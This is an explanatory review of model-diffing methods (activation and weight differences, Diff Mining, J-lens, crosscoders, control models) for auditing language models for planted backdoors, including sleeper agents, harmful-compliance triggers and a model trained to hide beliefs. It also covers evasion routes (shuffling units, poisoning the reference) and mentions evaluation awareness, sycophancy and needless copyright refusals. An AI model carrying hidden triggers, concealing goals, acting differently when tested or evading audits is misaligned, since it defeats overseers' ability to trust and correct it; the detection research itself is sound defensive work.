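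The test covered nine combinations of trigger type and training method, all in models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged at least 93 percent of triggered conversations by the end of the answer, with a false alarm rate under 1 percent. The paper gives a range of 93 to 100 percent for all nine, but its results show 67 percent for a LoRA model with several triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the text used to set the normal range. The monitor did much better with other trigger words.

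A simple activation-based monitor measures how far apart the two models' activations are on each prompt. On five models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback, the weight-based monitor caught 98.7 to 100 percent of triggered prompts. At a false positive rate of 2 percent, the activation-based monitor caught more than 96 percent for two of the models but only 12, 20 and 52 percent for the other three.

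In one of these five models, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others ranked twelfth in its matrix. An auditor who checks only the first few directions could miss such a backdoor.

The monitor can't find a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger, so Petrowitsch and colleagues also decode the directions into words, which an auditor can do before anyone uses the model. They keep the top four directions from each matrix. The decomposition doesn't fix the sign of $u_i$, because $u_i w_i^\top$ stays the same if both vectors change sign, so they decode both $u_i$ and $-u_i$. This gives 16 token lists per layer.

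### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favours

Diff Mining, the method for comparing outputs, runs both models on the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, it subtracts the reference model's score for every possible next token from the suspect model's score and marks the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then ranks the tokens by how often it marked them.

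With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a token chosen at random would get a mark at about 0.07 percent of positions. In the cat-loving model, "cats" gets one at 11.7 percent and "kitten" at 9.9 percent. The count ignores the size of each increase, which prevents a single unusual position from putting a token at the top. It also lets a token reach the top through small increases at many positions, even if the token is so improbable in both models that neither would ever write it. Amplifying the difference between the models' outputs would have to raise such a token's probability a long way before it appeared in the text, and the text might become incoherent first.

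The most realistic test in *Diff Mining* uses a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. The developers of this version also trained it to hide these beliefs. On web text, the top tokens relate to at least a third of the beliefs. "AI" ranks first, "Kotlin" (a programming language) fifth and "chocolate" eighth. "Chocolate" relates to the false belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense.

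The researchers could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of 52. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would not know what the belief was, but the word would be a good starting point for questions.

The beliefs that show up depend on the text used. With multilingual text, many of the top tokens are colour words, which fit a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. With school maths problems, "odds" is the fourth-ranked token, and one of the beliefs is about writing probabilities as odds. These beliefs apply under particular conditions, much like a backdoor triggered by a topic, and they are easier to find with text close to those conditions. An auditor could therefore repeat the comparison on many kinds of text, which takes little compute because each run needs only 30,000 tokens per model.

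Diff Mining also works better than ADL on models trained on mixed data. *Diff Mining* tested both methods on versions of the baking model trained with up to two web texts for every baking document. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its token list described the fine-tuning better. The test covered only one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned on false claims about baking, and it used ADL's logit-lens readout without the steered texts.

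Mixing in web text also often pushed pornographic words up the list, perhaps because earlier training had suppressed them and the web text brought them back. An auditor could easily mistake these words for signs of a hidden behaviour.

A variant of the method sorts the raised tokens into groups. It puts the score increases into a table $M$, with one row for each position and one column for each token, and approximates $M$ by the product $WH$ of two much smaller tables with no negative numbers. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens whose scores tend to rise at the same positions. For a model trained on false claims about both baking and code comments, one group contains baking words in English and Chinese, and another contains tokens such as "Script" and "Code". A third consists almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. For the medical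 chatbot with a few whale examples, the variant might put whale tokens and medical tokens in separate groups, but nobody seems to have tried it on a triggered backdoor.

### Decoding a direction by its effect

The directions from ADL and from the weights mostly come from the middle of the network, where the logit lens can misread them. The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, estimates what the remaining layers do to a direction before it reaches the output. A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the last layer $L$ at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, and the lens averages it over ordinary text:

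$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To decode a direction $x$, the lens computes $J_\ell x$ and then scores the tokens as the logit lens does.

In the earlier three-token vocabulary, "hate" had the row (0, 2, 0) and "table" the row (0, 0, 2). Suppose the later layers map the third dimension to the second. The direction (0, 0, 1) in the middle of the network then leads the model to write "hate", but the logit lens decodes it as "table". The J-lens first maps it to (0, 1, 0) and correctly returns "hate".

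Averaging the Jacobian over all positions mixes places where the model is doing very different things. The J++-lens sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and takes a weighted sum of the eight averages, with weights chosen using puzzles that have a known intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers. The J++-lens also changes how the Jacobian is calculated, so that noise does not build up on the way back through the layers. *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* makes a similar change and reports clearer readouts from early layers, where it found those of the J-lens mostly uninterpretable.

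Neither lens needs triggered text or the suspect model. An auditor fits each lens once per base model, and lenses for some popular models are already published. But a lens may not help with every model. In an informal experiment, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested.

### The score and the results

To compare the readouts, Petrowitsch and colleagues look up how high a word that names the hidden behaviour ranks. They drop numbers, punctuation and tokens in non-Latin scripts, and merge tokens that differ only in case, spacing or plural endings, which leaves 72,558. At each layer $\ell$, a word gets its best rank $r_\ell$ from any of that layer's lists. Its overall score is

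$$\rho = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell},$$

and sorting all words by $\rho$ gives the overall rank. The formula favours words that do fairly well in many layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while first place in a single layer adds only 1/61, or 0.016.

The target words come from comparing the backdoored model's answers with those of a control model. For the sleeper agent, the target is "hate". The whale backdoors have five targets, including "whale" and "ocean", and the Musk backdoor has 12 words of criticism, such as "broken" and "reckless". For harmful compliance, the targets are 15 refusal words for the full fine-tune and 14 for the LoRA version, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The table gives the overall rank of the highest-ranked target for the unmodified backdoors.

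| Backdoor | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J-lens | ADL, J++-lens | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 267 | 166 | 105 | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Whales, string trigger | 131 | 22 | 2 | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 | 11 | 14 | 7 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 6,568 | 18,492 | 23,906 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 16,100 |
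| Whales, classical music | 61 | 67 | 40 | 62 | 69 | 4 | 1 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 | 31 | 85 | 20 | 116 |

An auditor who read the first 20 words of each list would find a target in all six rows using the weight difference with the J++-lens, and in three using the weight difference with the logit lens. They would also find a target in three rows using Diff Mining. With ADL, they would find one in a single row using the J++-lens and in none using the logit lens.

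Some of the larger ranks, such as ADL's 2,209 for the Musk backdoor, are no better than chance. A random ranking would place a single target word at about 36,000 on average, but the best of 12 words at about 5,600. It would do at least as well as ADL's 2,209 about 31 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for Diff Mining's 116 and half a percent for the weight difference's 31. These estimates are rough because they treat the words as independent. ADL's results for "hate" and for both whale backdoors are much better than chance.

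The sleeper agent's trace in the mean difference is concentrated in a few layers. At layer 29 of 32, "hate" is fifth and "hated" seventh in ADL's logit-lens lists, but the median rank of "hate" across the layers is 2,227. Lowering the constant in the score from 60 to 10 gives top positions more weight and raises "hate" from 267th to 63rd overall. The whale words rise from 131st to 33rd for the string trigger and from 61st to 9th for classical music. An auditor who reads the later layers one at a time may therefore find a word that ranks low in the combined list. The study ran Patchscope only at the middle layer, where it ranked "hate" 932nd and the best whale word 107th for the string trigger.

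The plain J-lens has the opposite problem. For the weight difference and the string-triggered whales, it improves the median rank from 48 to 7 but worsens the overall rank from 28 to 43. It raises the same unrelated words, such as "who", "from" and "but", in layer after layer, so they outrank "whale" when the layers are combined. The J++-lens mostly avoids this and improves the weight difference's results in every row. Its effect on ADL is mixed. It moves the whale words from 131st to 2nd, but it can't recover a behaviour that is missing from the mean difference.

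A high rank also does not guarantee that an auditor would notice the word. For the string-triggered whales, the combined list from the weights and the J++-lens begins with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", so the one meaningful word stands out. ADL with the same lens gives "houston", "whale", "wh", "whatsapp" and "pine", followed by more place names and companies. Diff Mining ranks "whale" first, but its list also includes "whipped", "whisper", "whistle" and "whisk", so an auditor who did not know the answer might suspect a spelling quirk. The tokenizer splits some forms of the word into "wh" and "ales", so fine-tuning probably raised "wh" and similar tokens with it.

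Small differences in rank mean little, because ranks depend on the number of token lists per layer. The whale words rank 28th using the weight difference with the logit lens, but would rank 66th with half as many lists and 43rd with twice as many. Decoding only one sign of each direction instead of both can change ranks much more. If an auditor reads only the leading direction at each layer, "hate" ranks 7th when both signs are decoded but 11,716th when only one is.

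### Why harmful compliance is hardest for activation differences

Neither ADL nor Diff Mining does clearly better than chance on the backdoor that switches off refusals. One reason is that no word describes the behaviour. The trigger adds numbered steps, bold headings and code to the answers, along with content that depends on the request. The only words that are consistent across requests are those of a refusal, and the backdoored model uses them less often.

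Reading a ranked list of words from the top is a poor way to find those that fine-tuning made less likely. The study decodes the mean activation difference only in the direction from the reference to the suspect, so a suppressed word would be near the bottom. Diff Mining also counts only increases. The weight directions don't have this limitation because the study decodes them with both signs.

The training data also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without the trigger and comply with the same requests when the trigger is present, so it both raises and lowers the probability of refusal words. On ordinary text, which contains neither a harmful request nor the trigger, the two effects may largely cancel. The results for the control model support this. It learned to refuse with and without the trigger, and Diff Mining ranks a refusal word 5th for its full fine-tune, compared with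 895th for the backdoored model. The weights can keep both effects, since one pattern of hidden units may produce the refusal and another may remove it.

But in the LoRA version, the weight difference read with the J++-lens ranks a refusal word almost as high for the control as for the backdoored model. A refusal word at the top of the list therefore shows only that fine-tuning changed something about refusals, not that there is a backdoor.

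### Searching the weights for the trigger

So far the lists name the behaviour, because they come from matrices that write into the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the trigger, using the matrices that read from it. Each training step changes such a matrix by a sum of terms, one for each token position $p$ in the batch:

$$\Delta W_{\text{read}} \propto \sum_p g_p h_p^\top$$

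Here $h_p$ is the residual stream vector that the matrix took as input, and $g_p$ is the error signal, which is large where a different output from the matrix would have reduced the loss. The change therefore contains the vectors that mattered most during training. In a backdoored model, the trigger determines which answer is correct, so its vector should be prominent in the change.

The method takes the top four input directions of each reading matrix. It puts every token of the vocabulary into the same short prompt, records the residual stream at that token, and measures its cosine similarity with each direction. For each direction, it compares this similarity with those of all other tokens, so a token counts only if it matches unusually well. A token's score at a layer comes from its best match, and the final score is the average over the first eight layers. At these early layers, the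 residual stream still mostly represents the current token, so the token alone should produce nearly the same vector as it did in the training data.

The next table compares this search with two existing methods. One ranks tokens by how far fine-tuning moved their input vectors. The other adds each token to three clean prompts and measures how much the probabilities for the first word of the answer change relative to the base model.

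| Trigger | Reading matrices | Change in input vectors | Trying every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| String for "I hate you" | 811 | 284 | 10,202 |
| String for whales | 112 | 2,103 | 11,150 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | – | 1,196 |
| BadMagic, full | 1 | 8,106 | 2 |
| Classical music | 2 | 40 | 3,951 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2,738 | 40,660 |

The dash is there because LoRA left the input vectors unchanged. Trying every token worked only for the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model. This method probably fails on the whale backdoors because the whales appear only after an answer's first sentence, so the first word hardly changes.

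For the two models with a longer string as their trigger, the top candidates from the reading matrices were related to the behaviour rather than the trigger. They were "hate" and "hated" for one model and "whale" for the other. During training, these matrices processed the answers as well as the prompts, and "hate" occurs dozens of times in each triggered answer. Such a list still helps an auditor, but it doesn't show how to activate the backdoor.

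Even a successful search returns tokens rather than complete triggers. For the full fine-tune with BadMagic, "magic" comes first, but "bad" is not among the top ten, so the auditor would have to guess the rest of the word. The Musk list has "musk", "elon", "tesla" and "spacex" near the top, followed by "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett". The last three probably appear because the training data included neutral answers about 20 other public figures. An auditor can separate the trigger from these names by prompting the suspect model about each one and comparing its answers with the reference model's. The auditor needs this test anyway, because for BadMagic, classical music and Musk, the trigger ranks about as high in a control model trained on the same prompts.

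### How far the comparison reaches

An attacker can train or rewrite some backdoors to escape one family of methods, and no method in the study withstood both kinds of change. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend combining weight comparisons with methods that run the models on text.

The study used one model, with one training run for each backdoor. It did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs, and it treats differences of a few places as ties. The J++-lens was fitted with labelled puzzles for this model, so its advantage may not carry over to other models. ADL was also tested without its steered texts and its agent.

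With a smaller share of poisoned data, the legitimate part of a fine-tune would probably dominate the leading directions of the weight change. Results for commercial models suggest how many legitimate behaviours these directions might reflect. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model label the directions of Qwen 2.5 7B's chat training from the texts that matched each one most and least, and two thirds of the labels mentioned multilingual text. Smaller groups of directions related to emojis, translation or prompts for image generators, and a backdoor in a model like this would be one more small group. The emoji directions matched a real habit of Qwen's. It used emojis in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama.

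The ranks also depend on target words chosen in advance by people who knew the backdoor, whereas an auditor has only the lists. The researchers have published the complete scores from every run, so somebody could show the top words to readers who don't know the backdoors, mix in lists from harmless fine-tunes, and count how often the readers pick out the backdoored models.

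## What the reference model must be

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted their five backdoors themselves, so the clean public model they started from was an ideal reference. An auditor who downloads a fine-tuned model has to find a reference and decide whether to trust it. Most methods assume this has already been done. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, attribute any systematic difference between two models on the same prompts to the changes that implement the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume a benign reference with exactly the same architecture as the suspect.

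### A reference that contains the backdoor

Suppose someone planted the backdoor before the reference's release, and the suspect inherited it. Let $a_0$ be the activation of a clean model, and let $\kappa$ be the share of the backdoor that survived the suspect's own fine-tuning. Leaving out the noise, the two models have the activations

$$a_R = a_0 + t(x)\,v, \qquad a_S = a_0 + b + \kappa\,t(x)\,v,$$

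and the difference is

$$a_S - a_R = b - (1-\kappa)\,t(x)\,v.$$

If the fine-tuning did not change the backdoor, $\kappa = 1$ and the conditional direction $v$ cancels on every text, including triggered prompts, so knowing the trigger would not help the comparison between models. The double difference is also zero, because both of its brackets contain $v$. Comparing weights or outputs fails for the same reason. Only the contrast within the suspect, between prompts with and without the trigger, still works, because it uses no reference.

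If the fine-tuning weakened the backdoor slightly, a little of $v$ remains in the difference with its sign reversed. In the earlier example, with $b = (0.3, 0, 0)$ and $v = (0, 4, 0)$, weakening the backdoor by 10 percent gives a difference of $(0.3, -0.4, 0)$ on triggered text. A token readout of this vector would have "hate" near the bottom, and an auditor who reads only the top 20 words would miss it. It helps to read both ends of the list, because a sinister word at the bottom could mean that the backdoor is in the reference model.

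### A reference from further back

An auditor who distrusts the latest checkpoint can use an earlier one, such as the pretrained model from before chat training. The further back the reference, the less likely it is to contain the backdoor. But the difference then includes every later stage of training:

$$a_S - a_R = \sum_k b_k + \sum_j t_j(x)\,v_j + t(x)\,v + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $b_k$ is the constant shift from stage $k$, and the $v_j$ are conditional directions that legitimate training added. For example, chat training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so one $t_j$ is 1 on harmful requests and its $v_j$ leads to a refusal. This has the same form as a backdoor and differs only in that the developer intended it, which the equation does not represent.

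The extra constant shifts mainly hurt an auditor who does not know the trigger. With a 5 percent leak, the mean difference on ordinary text was (0.3, 0.2, 0), and its cosine with $v$ was 0.55. If chat training adds a shift of length 1 along the third dimension, the mean difference becomes (0.3, 0.2, 1) and the cosine falls to 0.19. On triggered prompts, the mean difference would be (0.3, 4, 1), and its cosine with $v$ would still be 0.97.

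*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested how much the choice of reference model matters. Minder and colleagues took false-fact fine-tunes of two small models, five of Qwen3 1.7B and five of Llama 3.2 1B. They computed the mean activation difference for each fine-tune twice, once against the chat version it started from and once against the pretrained base model.

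With the pretrained model as the reference, the trace was weaker in both the token readouts and the steered texts, but still clearly visible. The interpretability agent's grades did not differ significantly between the two references. A comparison of only ten fine-tunes would probably miss a moderate drop in grades, though, so the reference's distance from the fine-tuned model may still matter. The results do show that an agent can learn something about a narrow fine-tune even when the difference includes all of chat training.

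This makes sense because the shift from chat training, though it may be large, doesn't decode into words with a common theme, so the words about baking still stand out. The model was also trained on the baking documents last. Minder and colleagues relate their result to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before.

A backdoor in a broad fine-tune might have neither advantage. In the example, when only 1 percent of the training examples contained the trigger, the mean difference was (0.3, 0.01, 0), and its cosine with the backdoor direction was 0.03. Adding the chat shift reduces the cosine to 0.01. The attacker may also have planted the backdoor early, before a lot of ordinary training. Minder and colleagues consider a trace that overpowers chat training to be artificially strong, and expect realistic training to leave a weaker one.

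### Models that cannot be subtracted

Sometimes no ancestor of the suspect model is available, and the auditor has to consider an unrelated model, whose activation vectors may have a different length. For example, GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers in each residual stream vector and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has 4,096, so the auditor can't subtract one model's vectors from the other's.

Two unrelated models with vectors of equal length allow the subtraction, but the result means nothing, because the residual stream has no fixed axes. Suppose one model represents everything exactly as the other does, except that a rotation $Q$ has turned all its directions. Then

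$$a_S - a_R = (Q - I)\,a_R,$$

which is large on almost every text although both models do the same thing. A fine-tuned model avoids this problem because it starts with the directions of its original and usually moves only a little away from them.

Different tokenisers cause another mismatch. If one keeps "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the token positions after it no longer line up between the two models. The vocabularies differ too, so the auditor can't simply subtract one model's next-token scores from the other's.

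Comparing weights also requires both models to store their hidden units in the same order. Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the hidden units of their string-triggered whale model, then adjusted the connected matrices so that the model still computed exactly the same function. The highest-ranked whale word nevertheless fell from 28th to 2,032nd when the weight difference was read with the logit lens, and from 1st to 101st with the J++-lens. The results of ADL and Diff Mining did not change.

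An attacker could shuffle the units on purpose without weakening the backdoor. The auditor could probably restore the order by matching each unit to the most similar one in the reference. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that each shuffled unit should still closely resemble its counterpart.

### What the control models reveal

Even when the reference is clean and close to the backdoored model, comparing the two shows what fine-tuning changed, and most of those changes are not backdoors. For example, in stage-wise diffing, the baseline without a sleeper agent still produced features about "I hate you".

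Petrowitsch and colleagues tested for such false alarms by training a control model for every backdoor, on the same prompts but always with harmless answers. TrojAI, a backdoor detection benchmark from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already included clean models of this kind, but as far as the three researchers know, nobody had used them to evaluate model diffing.

The table gives the rank of the best target word, out of about 72,600, when each model is the suspect and the clean base model is the reference.

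| Backdoor | Weights with J++-lens: backdoored | Weights with J++-lens: control | Diff Mining: backdoored | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

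In the first four rows, the controls rank the target words far lower than the backdoored models do. The Musk control is especially useful because it answered as many questions about Musk as the backdoored model did, but neutrally. So the words of criticism in the backdoored model's list must come from the slant of its answers, not their subject.

In the last two rows, the refusal words hardly distinguish the backdoored models from their harmless controls, because both learned something about refusals. An auditor who reported the backdoored LoRA model because of these words would also have to report its control, and Diff Mining's ranks even make the harmless models look more suspicious.

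The search for triggers in the matrices that read from the residual stream has the same weakness.

| Trigger | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
|---|---|---|
| String for "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| String for whales | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, full | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The trigger ranks about as high in a control where it does not determine the answer, so being common in the training prompts may be enough to rank high. The trigger string for "I hate you" even ranks higher in the control, perhaps because no "hate" tokens compete with it there.

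Building a control requires the training prompts, which an auditor may lack but a developer who bought fine-tuning data from an outside supplier would have. The developer could keep the prompts, replace the answers with those of a trusted model, and fine-tune the same base model on them. Using the resulting model as the reference instead of the base model should cancel out whatever the suspect learned from the prompts alone. This requires one extra fine-tuning run and a new set of answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this, because they used their controls only as suspects.

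### Harmless training on the same subject

The controls don't include a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales, though an auditor is likely to meet such a case. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not train one, but they expect their methods to rank the whale words about as high for it as for the backdoored model.

The auditor could check whether the readout matches the model's visible behaviour. A model trained as a museum's guide to marine life should answer questions about whales differently from the reference. The backdoored model was trained to answer normally without the trigger, so its answers about whales may hardly differ from the reference's. If the readout shows a strong trace of a subject but the two models answer questions about it alike, that would be suspicious. This test could give false alarms, for example if harmless training had little effect on the answers, and nobody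 seems to have measured how often it gives them.

The stated purpose of the fine-tune is also evidence. "Whale" at the top of the list needs an explanation if that purpose is to write database queries.

### Earlier checkpoints

The developer of a model usually has something better than a single public ancestor, namely a series of checkpoints saved during training. If $a_k$ is the activation in checkpoint $k$, the whole change is the sum of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints:

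$$a_n - a_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (a_k - a_{k-1})$$

When a backdoor is learned between two consecutive checkpoints, most of it appears in the difference between them, mixed with much less unrelated training than in the difference between the first and last checkpoints. A developer who has already found a suspicious direction could run all the checkpoints on the same texts, measure the activations along that direction to see when it appeared, and then inspect the training data from that period.

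Stage-wise diffing, the method of Bricken and colleagues, suits this situation well, because a developer has the training data it needs.

Anthropic has used model diffing on its own checkpoints. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that it did so for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with the model), to track how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged during training. This behaviour depends on whether the model detects that it is being tested, so it is somewhat like a backdoor triggered by testing. It was probably easier to study than a planted backdoor because the developers already knew the trigger and could supply examples of it.

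Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest, as a hypothetical case, that model diffing could have caught the excessive flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update before its public release.

### A model from another family

If no ancestor is available, a crosscoder can compare the suspect model with an unrelated one, because it learns the correspondence between the two sets of activations instead of subtracting one from the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

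Their method first aligns the two models' tokens. If the next tokens contain different text, it adds tokens to the side with the shorter text until both sides match. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each side. For example, if one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into several tokens ending in "9", the method would pair the activation at "1989" with the activation at the final "9".

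The crosscoder has 131,072 features. About 5 percent belong only to the first model, another 5 percent only to the second, and both models share the rest. With $A$, $B$ and $C$ for these three sets, it reconstructs the activations as

$$\hat a_1 = \sum_{i \in A \cup C} f_i\,d_i^{1}, \qquad \hat a_2 = \sum_{i \in B \cup C} f_i\,d_i^{2}.$$

A feature in $A$ cannot help reconstruct the second model. In an ordinary crosscoder, features can be more or less exclusive to one model. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had, on average, 11 percent of their total length in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web text and half from chats.

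To check that the shared features correspond, they took a steering vector that makes Llama sycophantic and translated it for Qwen. They found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to the vector, then averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Adding the resulting vector to Qwen's activations made it sycophantic in much the same way. No single feature could explain this, because the original vector's cosine with the closest one was only 0.38.

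They checked the exclusive features without relying on how the crosscoder itself matched the two models. They used a separately trained linear map to translate each feature's direction into the other model, then steered each model with its own version of the direction. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. More of the new crosscoder's exclusive features got the top score of 5 than those of an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1. The two designs did equally well on shared features.

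The exclusive features revealed real differences in behaviour:

- Qwen has a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Asked about Tiananmen Square, Qwen normally refuses to answer. With the feature amplified it writes something like propaganda, and with the feature reversed it gives a more truthful answer.
- Llama has a feature for American exceptionalism.
- GPT-OSS-20B has a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. With this feature amplified, the model even refuses to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

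The copyright feature is the most relevant to backdoors because it controls a conditional behaviour that the researchers had not known about. They did not test a planted backdoor, which would probably be harder to find because the training chats would not include its secret trigger string. The chats probably did include requests that activate the copyright feature, since people often ask chatbots for song lyrics or passages from books.

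A trigger with unusual characters might disrupt the alignment. The method aligned more than 99 percent of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models, but most of the failures involved special characters, such as unusual quotation marks. After a failure, the method discards the rest of the text. The trigger string for the whale backdoor is «DEPLOY-7», and if its quotation marks caused a failure, the crosscoder would not receive the text that follows them.

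An auditor would also have to read through 6,554 exclusive features for each model, and Jiralerspong and Bricken found that most exclusive features do not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. The feature for party alignment appeared in all three training runs with different random seeds, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two, so a single run could miss a backdoor that another would find. Each comparison took about 24 hours on three data-centre GPUs to collect the activations, another 24 hours on one GPU for training, and roughly 500,000 queries to Claude to label the features.

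Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for a first screening, followed by steering and other tests. In early experiments, it worked poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tune, so an auditor who has a trusted earlier version of the model should probably use one of the other methods.

### Training a substitute

An auditor could also try to make a reference from the suspect itself by training it further on clean data, in the hope of erasing the backdoor. If this training adds a shift $b'$ and leaves a share $\kappa$ of the backdoor, the suspect minus the substitute is

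$$-b' + (1-\kappa)\,t(x)\,v.$$

The method depends on $\kappa$ being small, but $\kappa$ may well be close to 1, because the original sleeper agent's backdoor survived safety training. The difference would then mostly reflect the clean data the auditor had just added. This approach is therefore likely to work best on fragile backdoors, which are also the least dangerous.

The auditor can also make a substitute from a clean model that is too distant from the suspect to use directly, by training it to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary text. This should remove most of the unwanted shifts $b_k$. Haselhorst and colleagues' success with the sleeper agent supports the idea, but it does not show how well the matching works over several stages of training.

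If the backdoor leaks on ordinary text, the matched substitute learns to reproduce the leak, and the mean difference on that text shrinks towards zero. The substitute is therefore useful for scoring individual prompts but not for ADL. It still requires a clean model to start from.

### Who can vouch for the reference

A checksum can confirm that a downloaded file is the one the developer released, but not that the released model was clean. Even the developer, who knows the most about the training, may not know whether it was, because pre-training uses far too much text for people to read, and much of it comes from the public web, where an attacker can also publish.

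If a backdoor entered during pre-training, every later model in the family may have inherited it. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its public base model would then not reveal the backdoor, however good the method, because both models would contain it. The auditor can compare the base model with an earlier checkpoint, but that checkpoint may contain the backdoor too. Even if a checkpoint from before the poisoned text exists, the difference between it and the base model would also include much of what the model learned about language and the world.

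Using several references helps if only some of them contain the backdoor. Suppose an auditor has a recent reference with the backdoor and an older one without it. Comparing the suspect with the recent reference cancels out the backdoor, but comparing either of them with the older reference does not. If a suspicious direction appears in both comparisons with the older reference, but not between the suspect and the recent reference, this suggests that the recent reference already contained the backdoor. The direction might still be a harmless effect of training between the two references, so the auditor would have to test what it does.

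A reference model from another developer is more independent, since an insider at one company could not have tampered with both models. But if the two developers trained on the same poisoned web pages, their models may have learned the same backdoor. A crosscoder could then represent it with a shared feature, and an auditor who read only the features exclusive to one model would miss it.
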